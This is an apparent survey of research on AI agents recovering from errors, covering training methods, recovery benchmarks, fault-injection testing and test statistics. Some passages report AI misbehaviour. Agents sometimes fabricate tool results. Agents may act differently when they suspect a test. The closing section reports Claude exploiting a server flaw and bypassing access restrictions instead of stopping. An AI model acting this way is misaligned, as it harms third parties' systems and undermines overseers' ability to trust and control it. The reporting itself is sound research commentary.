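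Error messages also don't help when a mistake doesn't trigger one. An agent that types a figure into the wrong spreadsheet cell may see no sign of trouble until several steps later. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. They found that the agents' own errors often became recognizable only after several steps, whereas existing training data contained mostly errors that were obvious at once.

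Reinforcement learning could in principle teach agents to handle both kinds of error, but the usual reward gives little guidance. An agent that succeeds after ten failed commands gets the same reward as one that makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore added a signal for the share of tool calls that the environment could execute. They compared each run with other attempts at the same task, separately for success and for valid calls, and combined the two scores:

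training signal = (1 − λ) × advantage in success + λ × advantage in valid calls

The weight λ was 0.17 in ALFWorld and 0.5 in the other environments. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 31.2 percent with the ordinary reward to 41.2 percent, and the share of its context taken up by errors fell from 8.7 to 2.8 percent. The change mainly prevents errors. In runs that still contained an error, the success rate rose from 21.0 to 52.4 percent in ALFWorld but fell from 19.4 to 10.7 percent for a small model that answered questions about charts.

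### Corrections from a stronger model

For a language-model agent, DAgger's expert can be a stronger model, which can label thousands of turns. Lauffer and colleagues let the expert take over completely:

1. The student model works on a bug for a random number of turns, up to 30.
2. The expert continues with the same files and conversation. It receives no hint that another model wrote the earlier turns.
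3. The run enters the training data only if the final code passes all tests.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the context, but training does not reward it for repeating them.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. A run by the expert alone would have contained no example of how to continue after such a start.

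The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, initially solved 31.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0 percent. With a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones, it reached 39.0 percent, and with about a thousand more complete runs, 40.0 percent. When the student also trained on its own turns, it solved only 31.8 percent, losing almost the whole gain even though every run had ended in success. For the smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, including these turns made no difference.

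In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to DAgger. They had either the student or the teacher act at each turn, reduced the teacher's share of turns over training, and trained the student on the teacher's action for every turn.

They compared this with *on-policy distillation*, in which the student completes the run alone and the teacher then grades every token. The grade is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gave a token a 50 percent probability and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the grade is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would provide only one grade for the entire run.

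On-policy distillation works poorly at the start because a weak student soon gets stuck, and the teacher then grades long stretches of hopeless work. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, which the providers of many commercial models don't reveal. The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 problems that Li and colleagues could not run.

| Training method | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
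|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The low scores for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about the method in general, because it was trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods were trained on 2,338. The other methods differed only modestly. For the smaller student, the best method solved about 18 more of the 466 problems than on-policy distillation did.

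Another measurement supports the covariate-shift explanation. Li and colleagues compared the smaller student's choices with the teacher's in states the student had reached. Training the student to copy teacher runs first reduced the difference (measured as KL divergence) from 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With turn-by-turn mixing, it stayed near 0.10. But agreement with the teacher is useful only if the teacher's choices are good. The student's mistakes are also part of the teacher's input, and the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that these mistakes could make the teacher's choices worse.

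### Showing failures without copying them

Lauffer and colleagues' result with the larger student suggests that, in general, training data should keep failed actions visible so that the model learns how to act after them, but shouldn't teach the model to produce them. In practice, engineers *mask* a failed action by leaving its tokens out of the loss.

*Trajectory2Gym* applies this rule to single decisions. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an account by email address, the lookup fails, and the agent asks for a name and postal code and tries again. The failed lookup and its error message stay in the context but don't contribute to the loss, and the agent is trained on the better action that follows. Because such sequences are rare, Hu and colleagues also construct tasks in which the software rejects a call but the agent can find another way.

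An action becomes a training target only if the call worked, the whole run succeeded, the required steps happened in the right order, and any account or order number in the call had already appeared in the conversation. Without the last check, the student might copy a correct order number that the teacher got from hidden information, and learn to make one up when it doesn't have that information.

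After this training, Qwen3-8B completed 74.2 percent of tasks on Tau2, a test of simulated customer service, up from 25.0 percent. The training also changed the choice of tasks and the weight of each run, so it is unclear how much the masked failures contributed to the gain. The comparison by Lauffer and colleagues, 40.0 percent with masking and 31.8 percent without, better isolates the effect of masking.

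Researchers can also add a failure to a successful run. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong action, its result and a short remark about recovering before one of the expert's steps. The wrong action uses a real tool from the task, and the expert's step is still the correct next one. This method resembles the shifted camera images in driving and has the same limitation. It covers only mistakes that leave the expert's next step valid, so it can't teach an agent to restore a file it has overwritten.

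In *RIPPLE* (2026), a separate model inserts a critique at a point where recovery is still possible. The critique contains the error, the evidence for it and a direction for the repair. The model writes it using only the conversation up to that point, so the agent can learn to write similar critiques itself. Reinforcement learning then gives the agent separate credit for noticing the problem, diagnosing it and choosing a correction.

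### Generating recoveries from agents' own errors

Bu and colleagues' method, RoTS, searches for realistic errors instead of inventing them. It builds a tree of attempts at each desktop task:

1. An agent attempts the task four times, and another model judges which attempts succeeded.
2. On a successful branch, RoTS looks for a fragile point, where many of the agent's proposed next actions would be wrong. It restores the computer to that point and lets the agent continue, which often reveals a new kind of failure.
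3. On a failed branch, a model compares the attempt with neighboring ones, locates the error and writes advice. An agent then continues from the error with this advice.
4. After 32 rounds of steps 2 and 3, other models remove incorrect steps. The remaining steps become training targets, and the earlier history serves only as context.

The score that selects fragile points is

f = (1 − r) + c√(ln(Vₚ + 1)/(V + 1))

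Here r is the estimated share of correct next actions, V is the number of times the method has continued from this point, and Vₚ is the same count for the point before it. A point where 30 percent of proposed actions are correct starts with 0.7. The last term, weighted by c, favors points the search has rarely continued from.

To test whose errors matter, Bu and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 steps from different sources. They measured its success on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, and on tasks where it had to take over after an agent's error.

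| Training data | Success after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human runs without recovery steps | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human runs, 10% human recovery steps | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human runs, 10% RoTS recovery steps | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| RoTS runs, 10% RoTS recovery steps | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on recoveries from human mistakes barely improved the model's success rate after an error, while training on the same number of recoveries from agents' errors nearly doubled it. Those errors came from three agents other than the model being trained, so agents apparently share many of their weaknesses. The recovery steps in the two sets may also have differed in quality, so the type of error may not be the only cause of the gap.

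Too much recovery data can hurt performance. OSWorld success was highest when recovery steps made up 10 percent of the data. At 30 percent, success fell to 14.8 percent, lower than with no recovery steps. Even the final RoTS models sometimes kept re-examining work that was already correct until they ran out of steps. Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error in a draft. The trained model handled wrong drafts better but made less use of correct ones.

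### Supplying a lesson only when its failure occurs

Agents can also learn from errors by keeping written lessons, without any change to the model. But a lesson such as "if repeated searches return nothing, broaden the query" can do harm when searches are going well. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with ACE, a method that keeps and updates a list of advice in the agent's context. Removing the lessons about failures raised the average reward on a shopping simulation from 0.335 to 0.391.

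Sentry keeps such lessons outside the context. A monitor reads the agent's current action and last five steps. If the action has an invalid format, the monitor requests a corrected one. If the agent is repeating itself without progress or making claims that its observations don't support, the monitor diagnoses the problem and adds as many as five matching lessons to the conversation. It then examines the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovered. The monitor does not receive the final outcome of the task.

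With Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and monitor, the average reward on the shopping simulation rose from 0.170 to 0.468, and the share of SWE-bench Lite problems solved rose from 20 to 30 percent. When the monitor intervened without first checking for a problem, the shopping reward fell to 0.136, lower than the agent earned alone.

Ji and colleagues also copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry detected a stall or unsupported reasoning. One copy received the advice and the other continued without help. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5 percent of runs with advice and 33.5 percent without. Sentry's monitor judged whether the agent had recovered, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in about 82 percent of the cases they checked. The final task scores don't depend on the monitor. Advice improved the score in 74 pairs, made no difference in 101, and lowered it in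 25.

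## How often agents recover from their own errors

An agent looking up a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake one step later, then reopened the airline's site and resumed the search three steps after that.

Researchers measure recovery in three ways. They can read ordinary runs, mark the errors and check how many the agent resolved. They can plant an error and check whether the agent undoes it. Or they can start the agent in a state where something has already gone wrong and check whether it completes the task. Some tests combine these methods. *ParaRecover* (2026), for example, uses natural errors because they are realistic and planted ones because testers can control their variety and difficulty.

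The three counts can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in ordinary use and resolves 55. A tester who builds a benchmark from failed runs will collect mainly the other 45. If the agent restarts from those states and completes a fifth of the tasks, its recovery rate is 55 percent in ordinary use and 20 percent on the benchmark. Completing a task also takes more than resolving one error. An agent that resolves 90 percent of its errors but makes five per task will resolve all five only 59 percent of the time.

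Some errors also make it impossible to complete the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests for this by replaying a failed run up to a certain point and then applying the known correct actions. The share of runs that could still succeed varied between benchmarks and even within one, so a low recovery rate may partly reflect errors that no agent could have recovered from.

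### Errors in ordinary runs

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 errors. The agents resolved 725 of the errors without help. They recovered from 54.8 percent of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. The web runs came from a different agent program, SeeAct, with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the gap doesn't show that recovery is harder on the web.

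The table covers the desktop runs. The last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Share recovered | Errors per run | Unresolved errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as its predecessor and resolved a larger share of them. On tasks where all three models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4 percent of its errors, its predecessor 43.8 percent and Kimi K2.5 52.7 percent, so easier tasks don't explain the difference in recovery rate between the two Claude models. Kimi K2.5 resolved a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unresolved errors per run because it made fewer errors, so recovery rate alone is a poor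 way to rank agents.

These numbers depend on what the labelers counted as an error and as a recovery. Each error had an observable condition that would show the agent had resolved it, and the agent could do so either by going back or by reaching the goal by another valid route. Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labeled the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every label and, where the models disagreed, reread the whole run and relabeled it. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them.

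A recovery counted even if the agent never noticed the error, and in 172 of the 725 recoveries there was no visible sign that it had. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product. An error that returned after a recovery counted as a new one, so an agent that made and fixed the same error five times added five recoveries to the total.

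Among the 727 runs with errors, the agent succeeded in 60.0 percent of those where it resolved every error, 18.0 percent of those where it resolved only some, and 20.6 percent of those where it resolved none. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, because easy tasks make both more likely. Partial recovery may look useless because only runs with at least two errors can fall into that group, and those runs tend to involve harder tasks. Some of the labeled errors evidently did not affect the final result, since a fifth of the runs without any recovery still succeeded.

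Duan and colleagues also examined 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had resolved the earlier error before the later one began. The agent resolved the later error in 76.0 percent of pairs of the same type and 47.5 percent of pairs of different types. It may have reused a fix that was still in its context. But some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent that can always correct a misclick will resolve both errors in a pair of misclicks without learning anything from the first. Runs with many errors also have a large effect on these percentages, since ten errors resolved one after another produce 45 pairs.

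### Predicting whether an agent will recover

A monitor that could predict which errors will persist could intervene only in those cases. This matters because intervention can also do harm, as the advice from Ji and colleagues' monitor sometimes did.

In desktop tasks, agents were less likely to recover from an error once it had lasted more than two steps. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the slowest took 78. Agents resolved about 55 percent of desktop errors, and at least half of those recoveries took no more than two steps. Errors still present after two steps therefore had at most about a 38 percent chance of being resolved.

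As soon as an agent makes an error, Duan and colleagues' method, ReCoF, predicts whether the agent will recover. Its input is the task and up to five steps, ending with the error. Classifiers trained on past errors and their outcomes use the text and screenshots to estimate the chance of recovery, and a language model estimates how hard the error will be to fix. ReCoF then combines these estimates, and the language model's estimate determines how much weight the classifiers get.

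On 238 errors from tasks kept out of training, ReCoF identified 75 percent of the persistent errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 59 percent for Kimi K2.5. The language model on its own found 57, 57 and 44 percent. About 70 percent of ReCoF's warnings were correct. A monitor that relied on ReCoF would miss at least a quarter of the errors that need attention. Duan and colleagues did not test whether intervening in response to its warnings leads to more completed tasks.

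### Restoring an earlier state

An agent can complete its task and still leave damage behind. It might tidy a folder as instructed, for example, and overwrite files the user wanted to keep. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, therefore tested whether agents can undo an error and restore the computer to its earlier state. Their method, ReTRACE, works as follows:

1. An agent completes a desktop task. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the run only if it succeeds every time.
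2. They replay the run up to some intermediate state, which becomes the target. The same model, now instructed to go off course, then takes one or more wrong actions.
3. The agent being tested takes over for a limited number of steps.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The restoration counts only if these complete the task and the screen after the agent's last step almost exactly matched the target.

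The replay detects hidden differences that a screenshot would miss, such as an altered settings file, while the screenshot catches visible changes that don't disrupt the replay. Bang and colleagues had people review cases where the full test disagreed with a version missing one of these checks. The reviewers sided with the full test in 82 percent of cases when the screenshot check was missing and in 63 percent when the replay was missing.

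The table shows how often agents in OSWorld tasks restored the target without being asked. Each agent had its full history and continued as it normally would.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 27.0% | 13.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 computer use (2026) | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 12.0% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (2025) | 7.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
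| EvoCUA-32B (2026) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to restore an earlier state. But the restoration rates of the three general models fall as they get more steps. A lack of ability can't easily explain this, since extra time should not make an error harder to undo. The rates probably fall because the test checks the state at the end of the allotted steps. If an agent undoes the error at once and then continues the task, it has left the restored state by then, so the restoration isn't counted.

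When Bang and colleagues explicitly told agents to return to the target, the success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across OSWorld and similar Windows tasks. Part of this gain may have come from telling agents more clearly where to stop. General models improved most, while EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which had additional training in operating computers, improved least. Bang and colleagues suggest that training only on steady progress toward a goal weakens the ability to go back. That fits what is known about imitation learning, but two specialized models are too few to separate the effect of this training from other differences between models.

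Better restoration did little to improve task success. In another experiment, a separate model monitored each run for errors, chose a state to return to and had the agent restore it. Success rose from 70.3 to 71.8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8 to 41.6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent for EvoCUA and from 17.3 to 15.7 percent for UI-TARS. With only two runs per setting, most of these changes are no larger than ordinary variation between runs. Failed restorations can do harm because agents sometimes continue as if the restoration had worked; one agent, for example, tried to pick a font from a menu that was no longer open.

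Bang and colleagues took tasks that EvoCUA had failed and used replay to restore the computer to its exact state at a point before the error. New attempts from there succeeded more often than attempts from the beginning, though the advantage shrank over five tries.

On OSWorld tasks, Duan and colleagues report a recovery rate of 65.9 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and Bang and colleagues report a restoration rate of 6.4 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The rates are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose an agent saves a report under the wrong name, notices, and saves it again under the right one. This counts as a recovery in ReInBench because the agent has reached the goal by a valid route, but it would probably count as a failure in ReTRACE because the extra file remains and the screen may look different. The errors also differ, since those in ReInBench are an agent's ordinary mistakes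 and those in ReTRACE are deliberate.

The ReInBench measure is the more useful of the two for someone who only needs the report. When an agent works with customer accounts or shared files, the changes it leaves behind may matter more than whether it finished the task.

### Completing a task after an error

Bu and colleagues developed RoTS, a training method that uses agents' own errors, and a test called GUI-RobustEval. The test has 1,216 cases based on failed runs by 12 desktop agents. People located the decisive error in each run and fixed any unrelated mistakes before it. The tested agent receives the run's history and takes over at the error or up to five steps later. A language model judges whether the agent notices the problem immediately.

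| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed, 0 steps later | Completed, 1 step later | Completed, 5 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 (2025) | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B (2025) | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (2025) | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B (2025) | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B (2026) | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 33.2% |

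Every agent did worse when it took over later after an error. The drop from one step to five is the safer comparison, because the paper describes the 0-step condition both as the state right after the error and as a correct history without the error. Errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than slips such as a misplaced click.

Noticing an error was not enough to recover from it. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that locates buttons and fields on the screen, more than doubled the number of tasks GPT 5.1 completed, although GPT 5.1 noticed errors about as often without it. Much of GPT 5.1's poor recovery therefore seems to have come from inaccurate clicking. Bu and colleagues, who created the test, disclose in the paper that they work for Alibaba Cloud, which also developed the Qwen3-VL and RoTS models.

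Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, ran a similar test on longer tasks, which averaged more than 60 steps and often involved several applications. Each of six agents took over its own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the error. The 2026 models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Kimi-K3 completed 23.7, 21.7 and 12.0 percent of their cases, respectively. No smaller open model completed more than 4.6 percent.

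These rates look poor partly because of how Hu and colleagues selected the cases. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0 percent of the same tasks from a clean start, and its test cases come from only 27 failed runs. If it made an error in another run but recovered and succeeded, the test left out that run.

The errors were also easy for agents to miss. Only 19 percent were slips in execution. The rest were mostly misread information, bad plans and stopping too soon. The typical error became apparent 17 steps later, whereas agents in ReInBench that recovered from an error had usually noticed it after about one step.

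Hu and colleagues gave agents hints to find out which part of recovery was failing. Together, the three strongest models completed 18.0 percent of cases without help, 24.3 percent when told that an earlier error existed, and 36.8 percent when told where and what it was. So finding the error was a bigger obstacle than suspecting one, but the models still failed in nearly two thirds of cases when told its location. In tasks that involved several applications, the location hint helped agents return to the application where the error began, raising the share of runs in which they did so from 33 to 93 percent. Only about one in ten of the runs that went back succeeded.

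No agent recovered in cases where it took more than 25 steps after the error. By then it could no longer see the error, because agents received only the latest 20 screenshots. However, the published rates imply that the three strongest models had fewer than 20 such cases combined, so their true recovery rate could be as high as about 15 percent.

### What an error costs

Tests based on failed runs don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the error and how much from the task. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the AI agent company Letta, reports on coding agents that started with the files and history left by failed runs of GPT-4o-mini. They completed 11.2 percent of tasks on average, compared with 26.3 percent from a clean start. But the recovery test included only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed. Those tasks are probably harder than average, which would explain part of the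 drop.

The models also ranked differently in the recovery test than they did from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet dropped from first to third, while GPT-5 came first despite completing only 20.2 percent of tasks from a clean start. Agents did worst when given the full history of the failed run, and better when given only the altered files.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing phone agents on the same 80 tasks from a clean start and from just after a first error. The errors came from real runs by six agents, and Lim and colleagues included only those they considered recoverable.

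| Agent | Clean start | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 (2026) | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 (2025) | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| MobileRun, using Gemini Flash 3.0 | 78.8% | 67.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (2026) | 56.3% | 40.0% |

One recoverable error made little difference to the three top-scoring general models. An agent can even do better after an error, because the run it inherits may already contain useful steps. With 80 tasks, though, a gap of a few points could also be chance. GUI-Owl, which specializes in operating screens, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro from a clean start but scored 16 points lower after an error. The software around a model also matters. MobileRun, which has Gemini Flash 3.0 reassess the screen and revise its plan, completed more than twice as many tasks after an error as the same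 model did alone.

Lim and colleagues then compared two remedies on a larger set of 312 cases. The first remedy, returning the agent to the state before the error, helped most when the error came early in the run. It added 8.8 points in the first three steps and 3.4 points from the seventh step on. The second left the error in place and supplied the next action, taken from either a successful recovery or a failed one. The successful action made no difference early in the run but added 5.9 points late in the run.

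### GPT-6 Astra controlling robots

None of these studies of desktop and phone agents tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied its errors in robot control. The model looks at camera images and writes numerical movement commands, each with a note on what it should achieve. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra then judges from the images whether the command achieved it.

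Du and colleagues analyzed 12,163 failed actions across 12 benchmarks. The agent recovered from 38.9 percent of them within ten actions and from 57.7 percent by the end of the run, though some of those runs still failed later. Each failed action counts separately, so one long series of missed grasps can lower the rate considerably. The rate for the first failure in each run was 76.2 percent. ReInBench counts repeated failed attempts as one error, so its rates are not directly comparable with the 57.7 percent.

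Few recoveries used an alternative route. In one that did, the agent could not grasp a ball inside a cup, so it lifted the cup with the ball in it. Du and colleagues found 589 alternative routes and 6,435 direct repairs, and without the alternative routes the recovery rate would still be 52.9 percent. A direct repair required only that the agent achieve what it had originally intended, such as holding the object, whereas ReTRACE requires the agent to put everything back where it was.

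Runs with no failed actions succeeded 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for runs with one or two. As in ReInBench, harder tasks probably explain part of this gap. More than 80 percent of the failures come from one benchmark, RoboDojo, where the agent completed 22 percent of runs. The same model also served as both agent and judge. Its judgments of whether an action had succeeded matched people's in 79 percent of 400 test cases, and in more than 90 percent after the people reconsidered the disputed cases.

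Recovery depended heavily on the type of failure. The agent recovered from 68 percent of incomplete movements and 64 percent of failed grasps, but from only 36 percent of alignment errors, such as a plug held slightly beside its socket. When a tool touched its target without having the intended effect, the agent recovered 30 percent of the time. Extra actions did not close this gap. In almost a tenth of the grasp failures, the agent did not detect that it had lost the object and continued the lifting or carrying motion with an empty gripper.

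## Testing recovery behavior before it is needed

Du and colleagues could study GPT-6 Astra's recoveries in detail because they had more than 12,000 of its failed actions. A system that is ready for use fails much less often, so its testers have few failures to study.

If a policy's true failure rate is f, the chance that it completes n test runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for f gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A hundred runs without a failure are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent.

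The sample size for measuring recovery is the number of times the policy had to recover. Showing that recovery fails less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 recoveries without a failure. If the off-nominal state arises once in a thousand runs, the tester needs about 300,000 ordinary runs, or 50,000 hours of ten-minute drives. If every run starts in that state, 300 runs are enough. A smaller test of 3,000 ordinary runs would contain about three such states, and a policy that recovered from all three could still fail to recover as much as 63 percent of the time.

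Requiring a perfect record can also reject policies that meet the target. A policy with a true recovery failure rate of 0.5 percent meets the 1 percent target, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 recoveries without a failure. Testers can allow a few failures if they fix the number in advance and run a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed if each starts in the off-nominal state | Ordinary runs needed if the state arises once in 1,000 | Chance that a policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes |
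|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 473,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 628,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 773,000 | 46% |

These numbers hold only if the runs are independent and the test states are a fair sample of the real ones. Running a deterministic policy 300 times from an identical state gives the same result every time, so it provides no more evidence than a single run. Spreading the runs across different kinds of fault also weakens the evidence about each kind. If 300 clean runs cover ten kinds equally, each gets only 30 runs, and the policy could still fail in almost 10 percent of cases of any one kind.

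### Planting faults

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose while a system is running to see how it responds. For example, the tester can disconnect a sensor or make a database return an error. The alternative is to start the run after something has already gone wrong, as in the recovery benchmarks for desktop agents. Fault injection tests the whole sequence from detection onward, with a history the agent produced itself. Starting from an error state makes it easier to test rare and late errors, but the agent often starts with a history produced by another agent.

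*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that runs an agent with its real tools and stores every response. The software then repeats the run but alters one response with one of 12 types of fault, such as a timeout or a week-old value. The agent gets the stored responses as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once its calls differ, they go to the real tools again. A developer can then change the agent and repeat the same fault.

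The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. Most failures caused no crash or visible problem, because the agents confidently used a wrong value that a tool had returned.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials with no fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck. A test suite that consists mostly of timeouts and error messages will therefore overstate how well an agent detects faults.

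The same experiments show why a recovery test needs a control group without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, recovery was clearly worse only when a tool was missing (39.9 percent). The effects of timeouts, corrupted data and changed data formats were within the normal variation between runs. This variation also limits what a developer can learn by repeating a fault once after a repair. An agent that fails on a given fault 40 percent of the time will pass a single repeat 60 percent of the time even if the repair did nothing.

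Faults also differ in how long they last. In the tests described in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the software intercepts the first call to a chosen tool, and the fault's settings determine what happens to later calls. An agent that only retries will get past a brief fault but may use up its remaining steps on a permanent one. Some agents invented a result instead, even though the error message was in their context. When a tool silently cut off part of its output, the agent had no error message to consider.

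Asking agents to reflect on their work has limited value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* cites a 2026 benchmark, ReliabilityBench, in which agents that wrote criticisms of their own attempts were less robust under combined stress than agents that only alternated between reasoning and acting. The paper proposes a monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools returned.

Even a realistic fault can produce a misleading score. Suppose a tool gives an agent a false account balance and the agent makes a wrong payment. The agent may have looked up the true balance beforehand and ignored it, seen it only after paying, or never received it. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that these runs have the same fault and outcome even though the agents had different information. Only an agent that received the true balance in time had a fair chance to recover, so testers need to record when the evidence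 became available.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Cutting the test from 300,000 runs to 300 works only if the planted faults cover the kinds of errors the policy makes in use. Suppose a policy fails to recover from 1 percent of the errors that a test covers. If a tenth of its errors in use are of kinds the test omits, and it never recovers from those, it fails to recover from 10.9 percent of its errors overall, and more runs of the same test won't reveal this.

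Errors people invent are likely to leave out such cases. Training on human mistakes helped Bu and colleagues' desktop agent only a little, and a test built from them could also mislead. Failed runs from the system itself, or from similar systems, are a better source of test cases, though they can't include failures that haven't happened yet.

A capable agent may also recognize when it is being tested. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, the company found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, a fault that looks artificial will inflate its score. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses real operating system calls to make its tests more realistic, but with real connections, a mistake during the test can affect other people.

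Testers can estimate how often a fault will spoil a task by multiplying its rate in ordinary operation by the rate at which the agent mishandles planted versions of it. If a tool returns stale data in 1 of 200 tasks and the agent mishandles it 40 percent of the time, stale data will spoil about 1 in 500 tasks. This method needs far fewer runs than counting spoiled tasks in ordinary operation, but its accuracy depends on how closely the planted stale data resembles real stale data.

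### Fallback branches in an approved plan

Some agents write a plan for a person to approve before they begin. A careful plan includes *fallback branches*, instructions for what to do if a step fails. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database might propose to copy the records, check the totals, and switch over if they match. If they don't match, the plan would be to restore the old database from its backup.

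The reviewer can judge whether restoring the backup is a sensible response, but the text of the plan contains almost no evidence about whether the agent can do it. If the same language model carries out both branches, it will have to restore the backup with half the records moved and a context full of error messages, which is the kind of state its training data cover least. Even after the reviewer approves the branch, its reliability still has to be tested.

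Suppose the main branch fails in 1 of 100 runs. A reviewer who assumes the fallback is just as reliable would expect both to fail in 1 of 10,000 runs. If the fallback fails half the time, both fail in 1 of 200 runs, fifty times as often. A thousand runs of the whole plan would use the fallback only about ten times. The two branches may also fail for the same reason. For example, an expired password could stop the copying and then keep the agent from reaching the backup.

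The agent also has to enter the branch. In the example, a check of the totals triggers the restoration, but a faulty tool might report that the totals match. Agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* missed a plausible wrong value in about 41 percent of trials. If the trigger depends on the agent suspecting an error, a good fallback can go unused.

To test recovery directly, testers could copy the database, interrupt the migration at different points, and let the agent continue from each one with the history it would have there. They should score whether the agent starts the fallback when needed separately from whether it restores the database, because the two failures need different fixes. Reviewers could then see how many runs have tested each branch of the plan. If nobody has tested a branch, it would be safer to assume it has no fallback and require a person's approval before the agent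 proceeds.

### What agents did when blocked

A plan may also require an agent to stop if it can't proceed, but agents don't always do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites and servers, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

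Anthropic calls most of the behaviors "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). The company considers the real-world impact minimal and has been changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely.

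The cases show that the behavior occurs but not how often. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. That protects other people's websites but makes the tests less like ordinary use.

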